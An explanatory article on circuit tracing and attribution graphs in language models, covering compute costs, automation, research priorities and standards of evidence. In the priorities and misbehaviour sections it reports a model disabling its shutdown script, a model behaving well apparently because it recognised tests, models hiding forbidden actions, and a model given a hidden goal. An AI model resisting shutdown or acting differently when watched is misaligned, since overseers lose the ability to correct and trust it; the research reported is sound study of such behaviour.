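Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350. Edges can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and never to an earlier token, but more than a million are still possible. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many features to trace back from, and each backward pass covers ten times as much text, so the full graph takes roughly 100 times as much computation. Researchers therefore explore only the most influential part of a long prompt.

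Tracing short prompts on small models takes a modest amount of compute. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on one mid-range GPU to compute a graph for Gemma-2-2B, measure the graph's features on extra prompts and group those features.

Reading the graph takes longer than computing it, and faster chips don't speed up the reading. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person, so a thousand graphs would take one person about a year of full-time work.

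Testing one claim takes little compute, since a perturbation needs only a forward pass or a short piece of generated text. The difficulty is the number of possible tests. A graph with 300 features has 300 possible tests of single features and 44,850 of pairs, and pairs matter because one feature can compensate when another is perturbed. Someone also has to work out what the graph predicts for each test.

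### Reconstruction error in two models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for two models. The table compares the largest for each.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error for Haiku is nearly twice as large as for the smaller model, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features and was trained on five times as many tokens. Coverage may fall as models grow, since a more capable model probably represents more concepts, but a comparison of two models that differ in so many ways cannot establish a scaling law.

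The small model had only been pretrained, so its CLT learned only from pretraining text, while Haiku's CLT also learned from the kind of text used in finetuning. The sparsity penalty was constant across CLT sizes for the small model but rose with size for Haiku. A higher penalty usually raises the error, but Haiku's CLT also used more active features, which should have lowered it. Anthropic has not published the size of either model, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many features each CLT had per neuron.

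A CLT can also have a larger error on a smaller model. Draye and colleagues' CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B left roughly 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, which is about the same as for Haiku or higher. A proper scaling law would require training CLTs on a family of models, varying the number of features for each model while holding the data and the number of active features fixed.

Reconstruction error is also only a proxy for how much of the influence on the output goes through features, which is what researchers want to know. Draye and colleagues tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

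### From Chinchilla to reasoning models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an early study by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, showed that finding components and explaining them scale differently. It examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. Activation patching, attention patterns and direct contributions to the logits all worked at this size and led to a small set of attention heads and MLPs.

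Explaining the heads was harder. Those that selected the right letter seemed partly to track an answer's position in the list, such as second. This explanation worked for ordinary labels, but it accounted for only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

Later circuit studies have mostly used smaller models. Among models of known size, researchers have traced attention heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B, neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and learned features in Qwen-3 14B. Lindsey and colleagues made the best-known graphs of a commercial model, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024.

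Reasoning models add another difficulty, because they write thousands of tokens before answering. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, made this more manageable by explaining only what reasoning training had changed. They kept the MLPs of the model from before that training and added a small transcoder, or adapter, beside each one:

reasoning model's MLP output ≈ original MLP output + adapter output

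Researchers trained adapters for two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The change from the original MLPs to the reasoning model's MLPs was much easier to reproduce than a whole MLP, and required about a tenth as many active features. With the original MLPs alone, the 7-billion-parameter model's top prediction differed from the real reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters lowered this to between 9.2% and 13.6%. The resulting models also stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, unlike a replacement model whose errors build up quickly.

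Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to study why the smaller model writes hesitation words such as "wait". They traced this to 5,600 adapter features, about 2.5% of the total. Removing those features from the adapter shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, but accuracy fell slightly.

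However, the hesitation depended largely on computation in the original MLPs, which the adapters leave unexplained. Each graph also covers only one "wait" and treats the preceding text as an input, although the model wrote that text itself. To explain a whole line of reasoning, a researcher would need further graphs for the earlier tokens that mattered, and then for the tokens that influenced those. Hu and colleagues did not attempt this, and no published circuit seems to follow a long reasoning trace from beginning to end.

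### Automating the human work

Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting automates the grouping of features. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them.
2. A program records the word on which each feature is most active in every prompt.
3. Fixed rules give the feature a role, such as detecting one word, detecting a concept, representing a relation or promoting a word.
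4. Features with the same role and name form a group.

The rules label a feature as promoting "capital" if it is active on "is", "the" and "as" in different prompts, but always just before "capital". Seeing only the prompt where it is active on "is" could suggest that it detects that word.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program put 458 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A graph labelled by people scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it had only 21 features, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the program's labels were better.

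A more direct comparison used both sets of Dallas groups to change the model's answer for 49 other states to "Austin". The program's groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made groups for 38, while random features never did, so the program was about as good as people on this graph. But Birardi and Paulo had developed the method on this type of question, and it did much worse on questions about products and paintings. They also set the rules' thresholds by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them.

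Reinforcement learning can automate the search for edges. ACDC and similar methods start from scratch for every behaviour, whereas Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained one program to prune circuits for 12 behaviours in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. The program then removes up to 30 edges at a time, or all the edges leaving a component, and stops when it judges the circuit to be finished. Its reward is the change in

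Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left out of K candidates, f is the circuit's faithfulness, τ is the target, and w and λ are constants. Removing edges raises the first term. If faithfulness falls below the target, the second term imposes a penalty, and λ is large enough to make that rarely worthwhile.

The trained program found reasonably faithful circuits for seven new behaviours, and further training on each behaviour improved most of the circuits. The table shows how many edges each of three methods needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

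| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Syllogism with opposites | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target on nine of ten behaviours. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, it reached a faithfulness of only 0.72, compared with 0.89 for MechRL.

Khadka does not claim an overall saving in computation. Running the trained program takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But training took around 600,000 passes, so the method would start to save computation only after about 105 behaviours. The extra training for a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs for the whole search.

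The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named for six of the new behaviours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with hundreds of edges can include most of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. MechRL also doesn't explain what any component does. It would be difficult to scale up. Even in GPT-2 small, Khadka had to exclude induction, which would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

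AI agents can do more of the interpretation by proposing what a component does and designing tests. Goodfire's agents did this for single neurons, and their descriptions predicted strong activations fairly well. Predicting a feature's role in a circuit is harder, and Claude Opus 4.7 did only moderately better than chance in Anthropic's test.

### The dispute over priorities

Two leading teams have changed direction, partly because progress on these problems has been slow. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that bear directly on AI safety. They argue that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still seems far out of reach.

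Nanda and colleagues also argue that practical tasks are a better guide to progress than reconstruction error. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, but in hindsight a lower error did not show what the tool could do. On one practical task, the team expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

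Nanda and colleagues now recommend trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found, without examining its internals, that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. Once the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The recommendation does not exclude circuit tracing, which they say should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

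Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

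An OpenAI researcher defended the original aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The essay argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is only pretending to cooperate. It also argues that future models may be very different, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will fail. As evidence of progress, it compares the Mary-and-John circuit, which had more than two dozen whole attention heads, with circuits in weight-sparse models, which explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But the weight-sparse models were built to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much work it would take to explain an existing large model.

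The essay accepts that every current method would score zero on the strictest tests, and presents this as room for measurable improvement. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. Good partial explanations are a more realistic aim, but self-repair and components that oppose the answer make even those hard to trust, and the aim then looks much like the pragmatic one.

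Another commenter saw a problem for the pragmatic side, since training a model against one of its internal signals may teach it to hide whatever the signal detects. Deeper understanding might be harder for the model to evade. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that interpretability methods take a lot of resources to use but have to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. Research that improves understanding without outperforming those methods may therefore disappear.

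Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to continue with ambitious work, and several of its defenders also support pragmatic projects. The two sides disagree mainly about whether ambitious work can produce useful results soon enough, which depends partly on how much of the reading and testing AI can take over.

### Circuits in investigations of misbehaviour

Some current investigations use a model's internals without tracing a circuit. Nanda and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because the model recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the recognition affected behaviour, but did not identify what in the prompts had caused the model to recognise the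 tests. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler direction.

Circuit-level evidence can add the earlier steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to users who said they intended harm, and tracing attention linked this behavior to the heads that select an answer. Anthropic has also traced circuits in a model that researchers had given a hidden goal. Both were controlled experiments, so researchers could compare many similar prompts.

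Lindsey says that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Finding what drove the decision calls for tracing upstream. But an incident may involve an agent that has taken a long series of actions, and graphs take the most computation and the most time to read when the context is long. Graphs are even less likely to be used for constant monitoring, because a monitor has to check every response and a graph can need thousands of backward passes for a single token.

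## How much confidence an untested circuit deserves

Anyone can generate an attribution graph on Neuronpedia, but testing one takes much more work, so many graphs probably go untested. An untested circuit is a hypothesis, and how much confidence it deserves depends on the kind of evidence behind it, the number of steps it contains, and how often similar hypotheses turn out to be right.

### A ladder of evidence

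*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that A and B occur together. Interventional evidence shows that changing A changes B. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened on the same input if A had been different. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. For example, if a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal but may play no part in the decision. If changing those activations causes refusals, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also affect it, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompts.

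Circuit tracing needs finer steps than these three.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible graph | In the replacement model, these features add up to this output | Whether the original model works this way |
| A gradient ranking | These components are worth testing first | The size and sign of their effects |
| A single successful intervention | Changing this part, this strongly, changes this output | The route, and whether other parts would do the same |
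| Predictions that hold on new prompts | The part has this effect on prompts of this kind | Other kinds of prompts, and rival circuits |
| Stability across methods | The result does not depend on one researcher's choices | Errors that the methods share |
| A proof over a stated domain | The circuit matches the model to within a stated error throughout the domain | Inputs outside it, other circuits, and the labels |

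*DifFRACT* points out that the results of perturbing the replacement model agree with the graph by definition. A graph can therefore pass every internal check and still be wrong.

Gradient rankings are better at finding important connections than at measuring them. *FlyHack* (2026) compared rankings with direct tests of every connection in a visual model based on a map of real neural wiring. Important connections ranked high whether the test replaced an activation with zero, an average or another input's value, but the estimated effect sizes were meaningful only for the replacement used to compute them. A low rank is also weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter. Across 20 combinations of model and behaviour, integrated gradients left 127 of the 400 most important connections outside its top 40 for each combination, and edge attribution patching left out 72. About half of the missed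 connections were inhibitory.

People can easily conclude too much from a single successful intervention. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight people tried to correct a model's mistakes by changing its internal components. One said that removing an activation and seeing the model succeed was "a proof for the hypothesis". The same person was among five who later volunteered that their causal claims had limits.

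*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports 36,000 interventions in which the direction of an edge almost always matched the measured effect, at least 95% of the time on every graph. This is good evidence about single edges, but each test changed one feature and measured the feature at the other end of the edge, so it did not show that a whole path explains the model's output.

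To test predictions on new prompts, researchers have to set some prompts aside. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) chose features on 70% of its prompts and tested them on the other 30%, against a control of random ablations in the same layers. It then repeated the procedure on a second family of models, choosing new features for each model.

Stability across methods matters because one careful analysis can look conclusive until another contradicts it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group multiplication, a generalised form of multiplication. A third study found that both were partly right but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Even within a single study, Mahale got contradictory accounts of the Mary-and-John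 task from different defensible settings.

A proof can guarantee that a circuit's outputs match the model's throughout a region without showing what each component represents. A researcher who wants to say that a feature stands for "Texas" still has to test that label.

### How belief shrinks along a chain

Suppose that a graph has five links, and that each is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show why long explanations deserve caution. The chance that the whole chain is right is

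0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A graph can therefore look convincing at every step and still have a 41% chance of containing a mistake. A weaker claim, such as that the first feature affects the output, deserves more confidence because it could still be true if one link in the middle were wrong.

Real links are rarely independent, because they come from the same transcoder and often from the same person's labels. Suppose the transcoder handles half of all prompts well, with links that are right 98% of the time, and the other half badly, with links that are right 82% of the time. The average link is still 90% reliable, but the chance that all five are right is

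(0.98⁵ + 0.82⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.64

The probability that a whole chain is correct depends on how errors in its links are correlated. If each of five links has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct ranges from 50%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 90%, if they are always right or wrong together.

Because errors are correlated, testing one link also provides information about the others. In the example with two kinds of prompts, finding a wrong link makes it 90% likely that the prompt is one the transcoder handles badly, and lowers the chance that any other given link is right from 90% to about 84%. A researcher who finds one error should therefore recheck the whole graph instead of only repairing that link.

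### How belief rises after a test

Now suppose that a researcher gives a hypothesis a 40% chance of being true. A true hypothesis passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a false one passes 30% of the time. These numbers are invented too. If the hypothesis passes, Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

One successful test raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 40% to 67%, which is far from proof. A second success raises it to 86%, but only if passing the first test doesn't make a false hypothesis more likely to pass the second. Repeating the same steering experiment on a similar prompt doesn't meet that condition.

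A failure would lower the probability to about 9%. But if backup components hide real effects so often that true hypotheses pass only 60% of the time, a failure would lower it only to 28%.

Trying several interventions and reporting the best one weakens the evidence. If a false hypothesis has a 30% chance of passing each try, it has a 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92% chance of passing at least one of seven independent tries, and a true one almost always passes at least one. The best result then raises the probability that the hypothesis is true only from 40% to 42%. Tries on the same features tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure probably lies between 42% and the 67% that a single passed try would give.

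Testing many layers and reporting only the best one also weakens the evidence. Suppose a false hypothesis passes at any one layer 5% of the time, while a true one passes 90% of the time. A pass at a layer chosen in advance raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 40% to 92%. If the researcher tries 20 layers and reports the best, a false hypothesis passes somewhere 64% of the time, assuming independent layers, and a pass raises the probability only to about 51%. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another, or by giving the control the same choice of layers.

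The most useful tests are those that false hypotheses rarely pass. Birardi and Paulo found that random features often suppressed the model's original answer, and did so more than the labelled features in three of the four question types, but almost never produced the intended new answer. Predicting that replacing certain features with specific others will change "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore a much stronger test than predicting that suppressing them will remove "Austin".

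### The missing survival rate

The 40% starting point should come from experience, but there appears to be no published rate at which hypotheses from attribution graphs hold up when tested. The best-known figures measure other things. The estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts is a judgement about how useful the graphs were, and the 0.72 correlation is between predicted and measured influence for pairs of features.

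Birardi and Paulo's swaps come closer, with success rates from 18.9% for painters to 77.8% for authors. But a failed swap doesn't always mean the label is wrong. Most successes occurred at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9 instead of the default of 20, so a researcher using only the default would have rejected many good groups. Some capitals were also hard to produce, possibly because the model rarely names them.

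Circuits with known mechanisms provide another partial answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles were known from the programs behind them. An agent observed each component's activity, proposed a role, tested the proposal by intervention, and tried again if the test refuted it.

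The best agent sorted 79% of components correctly into five categories, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. Written descriptions were harder, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is partly correct and 1 is correct. Even after a round of testing, many explanations were wrong or incomplete. The stronger agents usually started from reasonable hypotheses but failed at testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. These circuits had an average of two components, so 79% would be far too high a starting confidence for a long path in a large model.

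To measure a survival rate, researchers would have to choose prompts at random, write down what each graph predicts, test every prediction, and report the failures. Until someone does this, the starting probability is a judgement, and researchers should check how much it affects the result. In the example above, starting at 20% instead of 40% gives a probability of 43% after one success, and starting at 60% gives 82%.

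### Audits of published claims

Two audits examined whether papers state their conclusions as cautiously as their methods require. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for evidence to single out the claimed cause. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components must account for every causal route, patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the measure must capture the behaviour in question.

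None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and three more did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are not an estimate of how common the problem is.

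Their second sample had 30 papers and two coders, who again found no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Such a section would rarely be apparent from an abstract, so this result is very weak evidence about the full papers. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems harsh, because a paper can test an assumption thoroughly without calling it one. They recorded no test of falsifiability for the Mary-and-John paper, but in it Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show that their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some.

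Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. They judged 53.5% of the claims to be worded too strongly, or 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%.

These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main classification, with some human checks, and found only 41.9% of claims too strong when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Across seven language models, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. Hedges did not affect the coding, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules class the word as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one.

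Joshi and colleagues warn against treating their figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Neither audit measured whether the claims were true, so neither provides the missing survival rate. But both are reasons to read "the circuit" as "a circuit that passed these tests".

### Disclosure and thresholds set in advance

Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits. The backup heads show why this assumption matters to readers. Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't make a circuit more likely to be right, and authors could fill the section with stock phrases. Lin and Liu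 accept that risk and want reviewers to check the substance.

Setting thresholds before the analysis makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. McCann did this for a transformer that tracks nested brackets and has about 104,000 parameters. He described the mechanism of one trained copy, then tested the description on that copy and on four others from separate training runs.

| Test | Threshold | Same copy | Other copies |
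|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 3 of 4 passed |
| Largest error in the weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation with patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation with ablation losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the original copy, the description narrowly missed the behavioural threshold, and McCann reported the miss instead of loosening it. But the description could not have failed the other three tests. He had planned to compare the model with a separately written program, but he built the description from the model's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. He had also planned to predict effects with attribution patching. When that failed, he switched to a form of integrated gradients whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical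 errors.

McCann discloses all this and treats the comparison with other copies as the real test, which the description mostly failed. The two correlations in that comparison also report the same measurement. The study shows that a threshold is useful only if the prediction can miss it, so researchers need to fix both the threshold and the source of the prediction in advance.

McCann also built a decoy by damaging the part of the model that indicates how deeply the brackets are nested. The decoy's behavioural score was nearly 1,000 times worse than the real model's, so the test can detect a large error. A decoy with a subtler mistake would be better evidence of how often a nearly right explanation passes.

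### Continuous review and checklists

Some problems appear only after publication. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who applied causal scrubbing to the Mary-and-John circuit and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment on a blog post, where readers of the paper could easily miss it.

A proposed public platform would collect replications, criticisms and negative results. It would record which assumptions each claim depends on, and alert people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails. It could also estimate the claim's probability from the evidence. Nobody has built or tested the platform, and it would need many active users. Its estimates would also have to account for correlated evidence, since ten studies that share one faulty transcoder should not count as ten confirmations.

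Lan and colleagues built a small tool for checking claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads an explanation and checks it against ten items, including evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, tests on unseen data, comparisons with random baselines, and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of a Mary-and-John circuit satisfied eight items. It failed the item on random seeds and the one on whether the search had explored ties, which are cases where removing either of two components looks equally good.

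The tool checks whether the text describes the evidence, but not whether the evidence is sound. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this limitation matters. Its AI evaluator, which applied checklists to 30 interpretability projects (20 of them by AI agents) and ran their code, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that read only the report, or could see the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time.

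More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. That figure includes minor faults such as missing software, and a project failed an item if a problem turned up in any of three evaluation runs. Still, the evaluator found 51 issues that the experts had missed, though it missed 20 of the 87 they had found. A checklist is therefore most useful when someone runs the experiments behind it.

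### Freedom to explore

Standards could also do harm. Critics argue that the field is too young for them, that methods change too quickly, and that formal requirements would discourage unusual ideas. Exploratory work does need freedom, and requiring a full set of tests for every graph would keep many interesting graphs from being published.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as activation patching have lasted long enough to have guidelines. Joshi and colleagues add that a narrow claim with clear limits can contribute more than a broad one with the same evidence. These replies answer most of the objection if the standards apply to what researchers claim, not to what they may study or publish. Researchers could then publish an untested graph as long as they label it accurately. Publishing these graphs, and later the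 results of any tests, would also help establish the missing survival rate.

### Wording for three levels of evidence

In an invented example, a model completes "The currency used in Kyoto is the" with "yen", and a graph runs from "Kyoto" through "Japan" to "yen".

For a tested circuit, a researcher could write: "We fixed the circuit, the interventions and the pass mark before testing. On 200 new prompts in five templates, replacing the 'Japan' features with those for another country made the model name that country's currency 84% of the time, compared with 2% for matched random features. Holding the later currency features at their original values removed most of the effect. Two other tracing methods led to the same explanation. The model uses this route for English questions of this kind, but it may also have backup routes."

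A description of a partly tested circuit could read: "Replacing the 'Japan' features with 'Mexico' features changed the answer to 'peso' on 9 of 12 prompts. We chose the intervention strength and layer using the same prompts, so this rate is probably too high. The features can influence the answer, but we have not tested the rest of the path or looked for other routes."

A report on an untested circuit could say: "On this prompt, the attribution graph suggests a path from 'Kyoto' through 'Japan' to 'yen'. The graph has a completeness score of 0.74 and doesn't explain why the attention heads attend to particular tokens. We have not tested the path in the original model. If our explanation is right, replacing 'Japan' with 'Mexico' should change the answer to 'peso'. We would abandon the explanation if no reasonable intervention strength produced that change."
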